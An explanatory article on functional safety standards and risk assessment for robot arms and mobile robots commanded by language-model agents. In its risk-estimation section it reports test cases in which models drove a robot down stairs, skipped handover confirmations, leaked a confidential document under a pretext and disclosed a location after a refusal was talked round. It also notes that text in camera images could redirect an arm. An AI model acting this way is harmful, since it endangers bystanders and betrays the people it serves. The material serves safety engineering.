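# Functional safety and ROS 2 security for robots commanded by language-model agents

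## How a language model comes to move a machine, and what functional safety means

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control or protective system working correctly when needed. Engineers have long applied it to equipment whose behaviour the designers fixed in advance. *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2022) gives the examples of emergency shut-down systems, railway signalling, crane load indicators and the interlocks on machine guards. Language models now send commands to machines too. An agent here means a language model that chooses actions and issues them through software tools, which may control a robot arm, a mobile robot, a humanoid or a laboratory instrument. The commands often reach the motors through the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), open-source middleware in which separate programs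 exchange messages.

A language-model agent that commands a robot concerns both functional safety engineers and security engineers. Functional safety engineers work on faults and mistakes, and on how often a protective system may fail. Security engineers work on deliberate interference, such as an intruder on a ROS 2 network sending a message that moves a robot's arm. The agent can give wrong commands even when all the hardware works, and text that an outsider inserts into its input can make the robot move.

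### From a sentence to a motor

Suppose a person reaches into a workbench to load parts for a six-axis industrial arm. The person types "put the part in the tray" to an agent running on an ordinary computer.

The agent receives this sentence together with a list of the tools it may use and, usually, a camera image. It produces only text and has no direct connection to the robot. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a function, such as "place object", and its arguments, such as "part" and "tray". An ordinary program around the model reads the request and runs the function. A reply takes between one and ten seconds, or longer if the model reasons at length first.

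The function passes the goal on through ROS 2 in milliseconds. Vision software finds the part and the tray in the camera image and converts their positions to coordinates. The motion planner then searches for a sequence of joint angles that takes the arm from its present pose to the target without hitting anything, and assigns a time to each step so that no joint exceeds its speed or acceleration limits. The search covers only the obstacles in the planner's stored model of the bench, which doesn't include a hand that arrived after the last camera update.

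The robot controller, usually the manufacturer's own cabinet, takes the planned path, fills in the points between the steps, and sends each joint a new target every few milliseconds. The drive is the last stage, the power electronics that feed one motor and correct its current thousands of times a second. The times in the table are order-of-magnitude figures for current equipment and vary by product.

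| Stage | What it hands on | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A tool call, as text | 1 to 10 s, sometimes much longer |
| ROS 2 | A goal message | Under 1 ms to about 10 ms on a local network |
| Motion planner | A timed list of joint angles | Tens of milliseconds to several seconds |
| Robot controller | The next target for each joint | Every 1 to 10 ms |
| Drive | Current to the motor | Every 0.05 to 0.2 ms |

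The slowest stage takes at least ten thousand times as long as the fastest. A gripper moving at one metre per second travels two metres in the two seconds an agent spends on a reply, so the agent always bases its decisions on an earlier state of the bench. Information about the task is also lost between stages. By the time the drive regulates a current, the signal no longer includes the fact that the target was a tray or that a person was standing next to it.

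### Nodes, topics, services and actions

Most of the later questions about checking and securing commands depend on a few ROS 2 terms. A node is a running program with one job, such as the camera driver or the planner. Nodes communicate in three ways.

A topic is a named stream of messages. One node publishes to it, and any number of others subscribe without the publisher having to know who they are. The arm's joint angles typically travel this way, many times a second. With a service, a node sends a request, such as "clear the fault", and waits for a single reply. An action suits jobs that take time, such as "put the part in the tray". The client sends a goal, receives feedback while the job runs, and gets a result at the end. It may ask to cancel the job while it is running.

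A cancellation is a request to the node running the action, not a stop button. The node can reject the request, and if it has crashed, it won't respond. Cancellations travel over the same network as all other messages. Most of this ROS 2 traffic uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a general network standard whose security features are optional.

### Three ways for an agent to command a robot

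In the tray example, engineers had written and tested the "place object" skill beforehand, and the agent only chose it and filled in the arguments. The list of skills is finite, so a reviewer can examine each one before the robot runs. But the order in which the agent uses them isn't fixed in advance, and a skill that is usually harmless can cause harm at the wrong moment, for instance "open gripper" while the arm holds a heavy part above someone's hand.

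An agent can also write a program that calls the robot's software interface, and a computer then runs the program. This lets the agent use loops, calculations and speeds that nobody prepared, and operate a robot for which no skills exist yet. A reviewer can still read the program before it runs, if there is time, but cannot review every possible program in advance.

A vision-language-action model acts at a lower level of the control chain. It takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs motion directly, as small changes in joint angle or gripper position, several to several dozen times a second. These outputs usually bypass the motion planner and its collision check. A person reviewing them sees only a stream of numbers, with no tool call or program to read. Developers often combine the methods by having a language model plan the job in words and call a vision-language-action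 model as one of its skills. Assessing a particular machine therefore requires knowing at which level the model's output enters the chain, because checks above that level have no effect on that output.

### What agents have done with real hardware

Two trials that Anthropic ran with its own Claude models show how fast the code-writing route is improving. All the figures are Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (November 2025) describes a one-day experiment held in August 2025. Eight employees, none of them a robotics expert, were split at random into two teams of four, and each team got a four-legged robot. One team could use Claude, while the other had the internet. Both had to drive the robot with the maker's handset, connect their computers to its camera and lidar (a laser range sensor), write a program to steer it, and finally make it fetch a beach ball on its own. The team with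 Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long.

The widest gap between the teams was in connecting to the robot. The team without Claude was misled by wrong claims online and discarded the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. But that team was faster at writing its steering program and at working out how to track the robot's position. Anthropic concedes that two teams on one day are a very small sample, and that the participants used Claude daily at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

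In June 2026 the company reported a second phase, with three trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*). A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved commands and released each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 for the earlier team with Claude. Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time of the first trial, could not do the work alone because it got stuck at the connection. The ratios somewhat overstate the model's advantage, since the people were learning unfamiliar equipment as they went, but the improvement from failure to finishing in about ten minutes within a year does not depend on the exact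 ratios.

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, with poor control. Ilie and colleagues point to the need to see the ball drift and quickly correct the next push, which people with a handset did well. They note that one of their researchers, who had more robotics experience, did program the autonomous fetch, and they expect that current models could do so with more time and supporting software. In the experiment, the model gained control of an unfamiliar machine quickly but was clumsy at fine contact with an object, and that combination is a safety concern for anyone working nearby.

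One mishap in the 2025 trial is more relevant to safety than the timings. The Claude team commanded its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, overlooking that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed for the people at the table until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off. Nobody was injured because the organiser was paying attention and within reach of the robot. Nothing had broken; the program ran, the message arrived, and the motors turned as commanded. Anthropic attributes the error to human arithmetic, though a model could write the same command.

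### The guard door

A safety function is a defined protective action whose failure would raise the risk. It does the organiser's job without relying on anyone's reflexes. The usual teaching example is a guard door, the only door in a fence around a machine, with a switch on it. When the door opens, the switch changes state. A logic unit registers the change and releases two contactors, the heavy relays that supply power to the drives. The motors then lose power, and the brakes hold the machine still. IEC (2005), the introductory Part 0 of IEC 61508, uses a similar example, a rotating blade that cannot run while its cover is open.

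The fence also protects people, but as a passive barrier, so it is a safety measure outside functional safety. The door switch, the logic unit and the contactors fall within functional safety because they protect people only if they respond correctly to an input.

According to the IEC, a designer has to specify two things for each safety function: what it must do, which follows from the hazard analysis, and how dependably it must do it (its safety integrity), which follows from the risk assessment. In the IEC's example, a valve on a pressure vessel should open in two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and the function must reach a stated level of integrity. For the guard door, the first requirement would be to remove drive power within a specified number of milliseconds when the door opens. A function can meet one requirement and fail the other, as a very reliable switch would if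 it were fitted to the wrong door.

A machine's safe state is the condition it must reach after a fault or a stop demand, usually standstill without drive power. This suits an arm bolted to a bench, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. The safe state also determines which faults count as dangerous. Under the IEC 61508-4 definition, which the manufacturer Schneider Electric reproduces, a failure is safe if it needlessly triggers the safety function and puts the equipment into its safe state, or makes such a false trigger more likely. For example, a broken wire in the door circuit is a safe failure because it stops the machine. If a contactor's contacts weld shut, the failure is dangerous, since the drive can stay powered when somebody opens the door, and the fault goes unnoticed until then unless something tests for it.

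### Random and systematic failures

The welded contactor is a random hardware failure. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia describes such failures as physical faults, for example from wear, that occur randomly in time. Nobody can predict when a given contactor will weld, but records from many contactors yield a failure rate, and a second contactor in series can still open the circuit if the first welds. This protection depends on the two failing independently. If a power surge welds both at once, that is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent channels.

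A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, software or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Suppose the designer of the guard door forgot that a person can walk in, close the door behind them and stay inside. Both contactors will then switch the power back on, as designed, while the person is inside. Adding a third contactor would not help, because duplicating a part does not protect against a mistake that every copy shares.

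Such mistakes are common. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and on machinery. The primary cause was specification in 44% of incidents, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%, so about two thirds of the failures were in place before the equipment entered service. Changes after commissioning accounted for another 20%, and operation and maintenance for the remaining 15%. The sample is small and concerns conventional control systems, so the percentages do not transfer to agents, but the categories do. When an agent misjudges which object is the part, the cause lies in training, the prompt or the design of the tools. Because no component has worn out, a failure rate like a contactor's does not describe the error.

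### Performance Levels, Safety Integrity Levels and the hourly figure

Engineers measure the dependability of a safety function partly by its PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Two grading schemes use it. ISO 13849-1 assigns a Performance Level (PL) from a to e, with e the highest. IEC 61508 assigns a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery, uses only levels 1 to 3. The PL limits in the table come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the SIL limits are those of IEC 61508 for functions that act often or continuously. The last column is calculated for a machine that never switches off.

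| Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | PL | SIL | One dangerous failure in roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 1 to 11 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

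These periods are much longer than the fifteen years a machine might stay in service, so they are easier to interpret across a fleet. If a thousand arms run continuously, each with a safety function whose PFH is 5 × 10⁻⁷, in the middle of PL d, about four of those functions will fail dangerously every year. A dangerous failure leads to injury only if someone needs the function while it is out of order. The PFH applies to the whole loop of sensor, logic and power switching, so an excellent safety controller does not make up for a poor door switch.

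Some documents express SIL as a risk reduction factor instead. On IEC's scale, SIL 1 covers factors above 10 and up to 100, and each further level multiplies both limits by ten. If a fatal event would happen about once in 10 years without protection, a function with a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years. The factor suits protection that acts rarely, like the valve on the pressure vessel, while the hourly figure suits a guard that a worker opens forty times a shift.

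A PL requires more than a calculated PFH. The component maker Phoenix Contact lists what goes into a PL: the circuit's structure (which the standard sorts into categories), the components' mean time to dangerous failure, the share of faults that built-in tests detect, and a points score for measures against common-cause failure. The resulting PL must equal or exceed the one that the risk assessment requires. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of the German accident insurers to the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, adds software safety and the prevention of systematic failures to the requirements. Neither has a failure rate, and designers meet them through reviews, independent tests and controlled changes. A low PFH is therefore little evidence that a function was specified correctly.

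### Which standard governs what

Five standards, one of them in two parts, recur throughout the field.

- ISO 12100 sets out the general method by which a designer identifies a machine's hazards, estimates the risks and reduces them.
- IEC 61508 governs electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry, and IEC (2010), the scope text of its second edition, also makes it the basis on which committees write standards for particular sectors.
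- ISO 13849-1 governs the safety-related parts of a machine's control system, including hydraulic and pneumatic parts as well as electronics, and grades them by PL.
- IEC 62061 governs safety-related control systems of machines within the framework of IEC 61508 and grades them by SIL; its current consolidated version, from IEC (2026), dates from March of that year.
- ISO 10218-1:2025 governs the industrial robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and sorts robots into classes, while ISO 10218-2:2025 governs the application and the cell that an integrator builds around the robot.

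A third edition of IEC 61508 is close but had not been published by mid-November 2026. The catalogue entry for Part 1, IEC (2026), lists it as still in development, with voting closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association, a British industry body, writes in *Standards Development* that it expects publication early in 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

The announced changes to IEC 61508 settle little for agents. According to the catalogue text, the new Part 1 clarifies the place of human factors, security and artificial intelligence, which it treats as a class of software technology. It limits the related requirements to the analysis of hazards and risks, and otherwise refers to outside guidance. For attacks, IEC sets no binding requirements beyond that analysis and points to the IEC 62443 series on industrial security. A team can therefore follow IEC 61508 fully and build a sound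 safety function without securing the robot's network.

### The arm at the bench

The arm has two separate routes to its motors. The instruction "put the part in the tray" took the command route, which runs from the agent on its ordinary computer (the model itself may run in a provider's data centre) to the tool program, through the ROS 2 nodes for vision and planning, and then to the robot controller and the drives. Designers can add a command checker, which is software between the agent and the robot controller that accepts, alters or rejects commands.

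The safety route is shorter and uses no ROS 2 messages. A sensor, such as a light curtain, covers the opening the person reaches through, and an emergency-stop button sits on the edge of the bench. Both are wired to a safety controller, which its maker has built and certified to run safety functions. This controller is separate from the computer that plans the motion. When the beam breaks or someone presses the button, the safety controller signals the robot's protective-stop input over its own wires, and the robot's safety circuits stop the arm and remove drive power.

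In each cycle, the person sets a raw part in a holder and withdraws their hand, then the arm picks up the part and puts it in the tray. The hand and the gripper use the same few centimetres of space, a second or two apart, and the gripper's timing depends on a language model. Only the safety route has a PL or a SIL. In this layout, no command from the agent, its computer, the planner or ROS 2 can override the stop.

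## Assessing the risks when the task is set by an agent

The designer has to work out what could hurt the person at the bench, and how badly, before choosing a light curtain or setting a Performance Level for the stop function. Under ISO 12100, the designer first determines the limits of the machine, then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and evaluates whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the designer reduces it and repeats the steps, because a new guard or program can introduce new hazards.

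The robot standards now rely more heavily on the ISO 12100 risk assessment procedure. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. In 2011, Part 1 gave robot makers six paragraphs of its own guidance on risk assessment. The 2025 edition replaces them with a single requirement to carry out a risk assessment in accordance with ISO 12100. Part 2, for the integrators who build the cell, also delegates the procedure to ISO 12100 but prescribes more of the input. Its list of tasks to consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes commissioning, software integration, changes to the application and disposal.

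ISO 12100 works best when the designer can describe the machine's job in advance. An agent weakens that assumption at every step.

### Limits of the machine

The limits state what the machine is for, who uses it, what space it moves in and how long its parts last. For a conventionally programmed arm they fit on a page. The arm moves one kind of part from one holder to one tray, a trained operator loads it, and the gripper pads need changing after a certain number of cycles.

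A person sets an agent's task by typing a sentence. It may be "put the part in the tray" one day and "hold this while I file the edge" the next. The second task requires the arm to stay still under power with the person's hands beside it. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Part 2 now covers the whole robotic application, which includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot and gripper. If the agent writes a new program after the integrator has assessed the application, the assessment did not cover that program.

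An agent may write several programs in an hour, so it is more practical for the integrator to assess the arm for any command the agent can send to the motors than to reassess every program before it runs. The assessment then covers the arm's full reach, top speed, greatest payload and every object it can grasp, except where something other than the agent restricts them. A prompt telling the agent to move slowly doesn't count as a restriction, because nothing forces the model to follow it.

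The time limits need a new entry too, because a provider may replace the model behind an agent while everything on the bench stays the same. The assessment should therefore name the model version, prompt and tool list it covers.

ISO 12100 also requires the designer to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the designer did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. ISO 10218-1 has included this principle in its scope since the 2025 edition. On an older cell, an operator who wanted the arm to run faster had to know how to use the teach pendant, the handheld unit for programming the robot. At the bench, a message such as "we're behind, skip the check and speed up" may be enough. People in a busy workshop will predictably send such messages, so the assessment has to include them.

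Misuse can also come through the camera, because a model that can read the label on a box may act on the words it finds there. A colleague's sticky note with the words "take these to the other bench" could redirect the arm without anyone intending harm. If someone plants the text on purpose, it is an attack and belongs in the separate cyber threat assessment that ISO 10218-1:2025 requires.

### Collaborative applications and robot classes

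The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Makers had long used it for light arms with limited force, and buyers could easily take it to mean that the machine was safe beside people in any job. Under the new wording, only an application can be collaborative, so the integrator has to show that this arm, with this gripper and this part, is safe next to a person during this task. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* (Sipes, 2026), a trade-press report, describes the same change and notes that some robot makers expect the new requirements to raise production costs. When an agent sets the task, a single sentence can change the application without any change to the robot.

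Robots now fall into two classes. In Class I, the manipulator has a mass of up to 10 kg, exerts a force of up to 50 N (about the weight of 5 kg) and moves at up to 250 mm/s. All other robots are in Class II. The 2011 edition required PL d or SIL 2 of all robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new edition keeps that level for Class II and lowers it to PL b or SIL 1 for Class I. At the upper limits of the two levels, a PL b function may fail dangerously ten times as often as a PL d function.

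The bench arm moves at one metre per second, so it is in Class II. The class describes only the bare robot, not what the gripper holds.

### Robots that ISO 10218 leaves out

Both parts of ISO 10218 apply to industrial settings. Part 1 excludes medical robots, service robots that deal with the public, consumer products for the home and equipment that lifts or carries people. It also excludes underwater, military, law-enforcement and space uses. Part 2 does not cover the mobility of an arm that an integrator mounts on a driverless truck or other mobile platform. Many of the machines that agents now command therefore need one or more other standards.

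| Machine | Main safety standard |
|---|---|
| Industrial arm and its cell | ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2 |
| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 |
| Arm mounted on such a truck | ISO 10218 for the arm, ISO 3691-4 for the driving |
| Personal care robot, such as a household helper | ISO 13482 |
| Surgical or rehabilitation robot | IEC 80601-2-77 or IEC 80601-2-78 |
| Electrical laboratory equipment | IEC 61010-1 |
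| Legged industrial robot, which may fall when it loses power | ISO 25785-1 |

Coverage is thinnest for humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards or cybersecurity. The ISO 12100 procedure still provides the general method, whichever standard applies to a machine.

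### Hazards at the bench

To find hazards, a designer goes through each task and each phase of the machine's life and asks what could crush, strike, cut or burn someone. When an agent commands the robot, it helps to go through the agent's tools as well and ask what each call would do at the worst moment. The table does this for the bench, and its last column shows what the agent adds, since most of these hazards exist with any robot arm.

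| Hazard | Situation | What the agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hand crushed between gripper and holder | The arm comes for a part while the person is still seating it | The command may rest on a camera image that is seconds old |
| Blow to the head or forearm | The person leans in while the arm swings | A newly written program may use another path or a higher speed |
| Falling part | The gripper opens or slips above a hand | The model underestimates the weight or calls "open gripper" too early |
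| Fingers caught in the jaws | The person straightens a crooked part in the gripper | A repeated attempt closes the jaws again without warning |
| Burn | A part is still hot from an earlier process | Hot and cold metal can look the same in a camera image |
| Cut or stab wound | The gripper carries a blade with the edge outwards | A request such as "pass me the knife" brings in objects that nobody assessed |
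| Unexpected restart | The person clears a jam after a stop | The agent repeats the failed call as soon as the robot accepts commands |
| Passer-by struck | The arm swings past the edge of the bench | A target such as "the next table" lies outside the planned workspace |

Stopping the arm does not prevent burns from a hot part already in the tray. That risk needs a different measure, such as a temperature sensor or a cooling rack. The table is useful partly because it separates such risks from those that a stop can handle.

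Two near misses from 2025 show how such hazards arise in practice. In one, a person's mistake sent the Project Fetch robot toward the other team's table, and no agent chose the command.

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models control a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot that runs ROS 2, as it carried things around an office. During testing, the robot drove down a flight of stairs. The model began to avoid stairs after it was told that it was controlling a wheeled robot, but the researchers point out that nobody could list every such constraint for a more complex machine. The model also often failed to tell stairs from ramps. Once, while trying to warn people about the stairs, it moved the robot closer to take a picture and drove it over the edge. Andon Labs, the company behind the trial, wrote that the robot "keeps driving off the stairs" when asked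 to clean the office. The researchers report no injury, but someone on the stairs could have been hit.

Both kinds of error matter at the bench. A model that has no information about its robot's wheels may also have none about the arm's reach or payload, and a model that mistakes stairs for a ramp may mistake a steel block for an aluminium one. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 benchmark NEWTON, in which language models reasoned inconsistently about attributes such as material and mass. Those models are old, but weight and temperature are hard for any model to judge from a photograph. An assessor should therefore ask which physical facts the system measures and which ones the model only infers.

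### Using a language model to list the hazards

Chen and colleagues address the related problem that nobody can list the hazards of an unlimited set of tasks by hand. Their system, ARGOS, starts from an instruction to a household robot, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing. Software picks out the risk factors in the instruction and looks up their physical attributes in a rule base written by experts. A language model then combines up to three factors into a hazard scenario. In the soup example, the robot brakes hard to avoid the child, and the soup spills and scalds the child. Finally, the model receives relevant passages of ISO 13482 and the robot's hardware limits, and writes a functional safety requirement, which in this example caps the robot's deceleration while it carries something hot.

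ARGOS expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 more specific ones, which a second language model scored from 1 to 10. For uncovering rare hazards, ARGOS averaged 8.21, against 6.73 for the same underlying model with a plain prompt. Three human reviewers then scored 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. They also rated ARGOS higher on rare hazards, by 7.26 to 6.43, though this gap is well under half the standard deviation of the scores. The judging model's scores were about 1.5 points higher than the humans'.

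The evidence for the safety requirements themselves is weaker, because only a language model scored them. Adding the text of ISO 13482 raised the overall score only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.97.

These scores all measure how convincing readers found the output. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a list of hazards that specialists had drawn up for the same robot, so the share of hazards that ARGOS misses is unknown. An assessor needs that number most, because a missed hazard gets no protection. Someone also has to decide how hard the robot should brake when carrying soup, since gentler braking keeps the soup in the bowl but carries the robot further towards the child. Chen and colleagues describe ARGOS as an assistant for experts, and the results support using it to add entries to a list that people have already made.

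### Estimating the risk

In ISO 12100, the risk of a hazard combines the severity of the harm with its probability. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. At the bench, the hazardous event could be the gripper descending while a hand is in the holder. An engineer can observe how a scripted program times this movement over thousands of identical cycles, but an agent may time it differently whenever the wording, the image or the model changes.

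Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. That is about four an hour, whereas a PL d safety function must fail dangerously less than once per million hours. The two rates measure different things, since most mistakes hurt nobody, but the gap is too wide for 99% reliability to count as protection.

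Measured reliability on a real robot has been far below 99%. Sharrock and colleagues tested six models on six delivery tasks, running each model five times per task. The models chose high-level actions such as driving a distance, going to a point on the map or taking a photo. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs. Three people who had not seen the building or the tasks before controlled the robot remotely with the same tools and averaged 95%.

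The task most like bench work was a handover, in which the robot had to wait for the recipient to confirm taking the butter before driving off. The models waited in 10% of runs and the people in 67%. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its dock six seconds after announcing the delivery. If an arm's controller treated a part as taken once it had been offered, the arm could move while someone's fingers were still on the part.

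Sharrock and colleagues also tested misuse through plain-language requests. They made it appear that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger if the model sent a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, possibly without recognising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text, but the person got round the refusal with a plausible reason. They offered to come and close the laptop, and GPT-5 gave the laptop's exact location.

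The percentages in Butter-Bench are rough because they come from five runs per task on one robot in one office, and all the models tested date from 2025. The scores also count any failure to finish a task, including harmless ones. Butter-Bench is therefore good evidence that agents skip confirmations and lose track of their surroundings, but it gives no injury rate for any machine.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure safety more directly, though without a robot. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,279 planning tasks in which some actions are dangerous only in certain circumstances. For example, putting a knife on a table counts as dangerous when a child is nearby, and a safe plan puts it in a closed drawer instead. The models received a description of the situation but not the danger rules. A program,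 rather than another model, then checked each plan against those rules.

On 1,044 of the harder tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner of the 23 models. It failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but just over 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model overall, but nearly a fifth of its workable plans led to a danger.

Zhang and colleagues separate two abilities. Let F be the share of tasks for which a model finds a workable plan, and SI the share in which it avoids the danger, whether or not the plan works. The share of tasks completed safely, S, comes close to the product of the two:

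S ≈ F × SI

For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, F (the share of plans that work) is 0.5% and SI (the share of working plans that are safe) is 41.4%, so S (the share that work and are safe) is about 0.2%. For Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, F is 52.5% and SI is 52.0%, so S is about 27%. Nearly all of this gain comes from better planning. The share of plans that work and are dangerous, F × (1 − SI), also rises, from 0.3% to about 25%, because the small model's plans rarely work at all. A team that replaces a weak model with a stronger one can therefore expect more dangerous commands to reach the robot, unless the new model is also better at recognizing danger. Among the 18 open-source models, SI rose by only 4.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, while F rose by 26.8. Three proprietary reasoning models did much better, with SI between 71% and 81%.

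The number of tools also affects the risk. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the tasks, F fell by 21.0% and SI by 17.3%. Keeping the tool list short is therefore an easy way to lower the risk.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on household tasks in a text simulator and found a similar gap between recognising a danger and planning around it. When the models judged whether a single action was safe, Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. In the other test, the models had to plan a whole task, about 22 steps long on average, in a scene with 96 objects and 12 hazards. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.19% of these tasks safely, and no other model reached 65%. Some of the hazards are minor, such as a dirty plate or an open cupboard door, so many of the failures would injure nobody.

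Both benchmarks give the model a complete and correct written description of the scene. At the bench, the agent has to extract the same facts from a camera image, which adds another source of error. However, the strongest models in both tests date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even the best scores, achieved under ideal conditions, left dangerous plans in a sizeable share of tasks, which matters more to an assessor than the exact percentages.

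### Evaluating the risk

In risk evaluation, designers decide whether the estimated risk is acceptable or needs reducing. They often do this by comparing the machine with similar ones that have a good safety record. Arms commanded by agents have hardly any record yet, and a benchmark score from a simulated kitchen does not transfer to a workbench.

A cautious designer therefore assumes that the hazardous event will happen, meaning that the agent will eventually send the gripper to the holder while a hand is there. The designer then judges from the bench itself how bad the injury would be, how often the hand is there and whether the person could pull it away. This assessment still holds when the provider changes the model, at least for hazards that a stop can handle. The hot part needs a new evaluation with each new model, because protection from it may depend on what the model infers from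 an image.

### From risk reduction to a required Performance Level

ISO 12100 ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The designer should first remove the hazard or lower the risk through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices for the remaining risks, and finally warn and instruct people about any that are left. Designers should rely on instructions to the agent no more than on a warning sign, because both work only if the recipient complies.

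If the designer relies on a protective device operated by a control system, such as the light curtain that stops the arm, ISO 13849-1 determines how dependable the safety function must be. An annex to the standard offers a risk graph with three questions, which the designer answers as if the safety function were absent.

- **Severity:** S1 is a slight injury that normally heals, and S2 is a serious one that normally doesn't, or death.
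- **Exposure:** F1 means that people are seldom or briefly exposed to the hazard, and F2 that they are exposed often or for long periods. More than once every fifteen minutes generally counts as F2.
- **Avoidance:** P1 means that a person could avoid the harm under certain conditions, and P2 that this is scarcely possible.

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | P1 | a |
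| S1 | F1 | P2 | b |
| S1 | F2 | P1 | b |
| S1 | F2 | P2 | c |
| S2 | F1 | P1 | c |
| S2 | F1 | P2 | d |
| S2 | F2 | P1 | d |
| S2 | F2 | P2 | e |

An industrial arm can crush a finger beyond repair between the gripper and the holder, so the severity is S2. If the person loads a part every 30 seconds, their hand enters the arm's reach 120 times an hour, so the exposure is clearly F2.

The agent affects the rating for avoidance. With a slow scripted arm, an experienced operator knows when the gripper will come, so a designer might argue for P1 and PL d. With the agent, the timing varies from cycle to cycle. At one metre per second, the gripper covers the last ten centimetres in a tenth of a second, about half the time a person needs to react. The rating is therefore P2, and the function that stops the arm when a hand enters requires PL e.

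The annex allows a reduction of one level if the designer can justify a low probability of the hazardous event. The handover results in Butter-Bench are a reason not to claim this reduction for an agent, as is the lack of any failure rate for its decisions.

PL e limits the choice of robot, because the whole chain from the curtain to the robot's own stop circuit has to achieve it. ISO 10218-1:2025 requires only PL d of a Class II robot, so some arms on the market could not be used. Changing the bench may be cheaper. If a small slide carries each part from a loading point outside the arm's reach, the person needs to reach in only to clear a jam, perhaps twice a shift. This reduces exposure to F1 and the required level to PL d. The slide then needs its own assessment.

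A smaller robot is another option. If a Class I arm with rounded fingers handles light, blunt parts, a collision might cause no more than a bruise, and at 250 mm/s the person has some chance to withdraw the hand. With S1, F2 and P1, the graph gives PL b, the level the standard requires of Class I robots. But if the agent can also pick up a sharp object, such as a knife left on the bench, the severity becomes S2, the required level rises to PL d, and the robot's PL b functions no longer suffice.

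## Deciding what the agent may do, and why it cannot be the safety function

The risk assessment ended with a stop function at PL d or PL e, and the bench's designer now has to decide what part the agent plays in it. The agent could plan the work while the light curtain and the safety controller protect the person. It could also advise the safety system, for example by requesting a lower speed when the camera shows someone leaning over the bench. Or the designer could leave out the curtain and rely on the agent to notice the hand and keep the arm away.

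The agent cannot replace the light curtain as the safety function. Designers may want to leave the curtain out because it adds cost and stops the arm for a dangling sleeve as readily as for a finger. The agent also already has a camera, and a model that can describe a hand in a photograph seems able to avoid one.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on artificial intelligence (AI) in functional safety, helps sort these options. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report contains no binding requirements and offers its classification only as an example, but assessors have few other shared terms for the subject. One of the classification's two axes, the usage level, describes how the AI relates to the safety function. The last column of the table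 applies these levels to the bench.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | The agent alone decides whether a hand is in the way |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for early signs of a failing curtain |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the stop logic for the safety controller |
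| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A model writes a fault display for maintenance staff |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The agent's timing changes how often a hand meets a moving arm |
| D | Stays outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | The agent plans, and nothing it sends can reach the safety controller |

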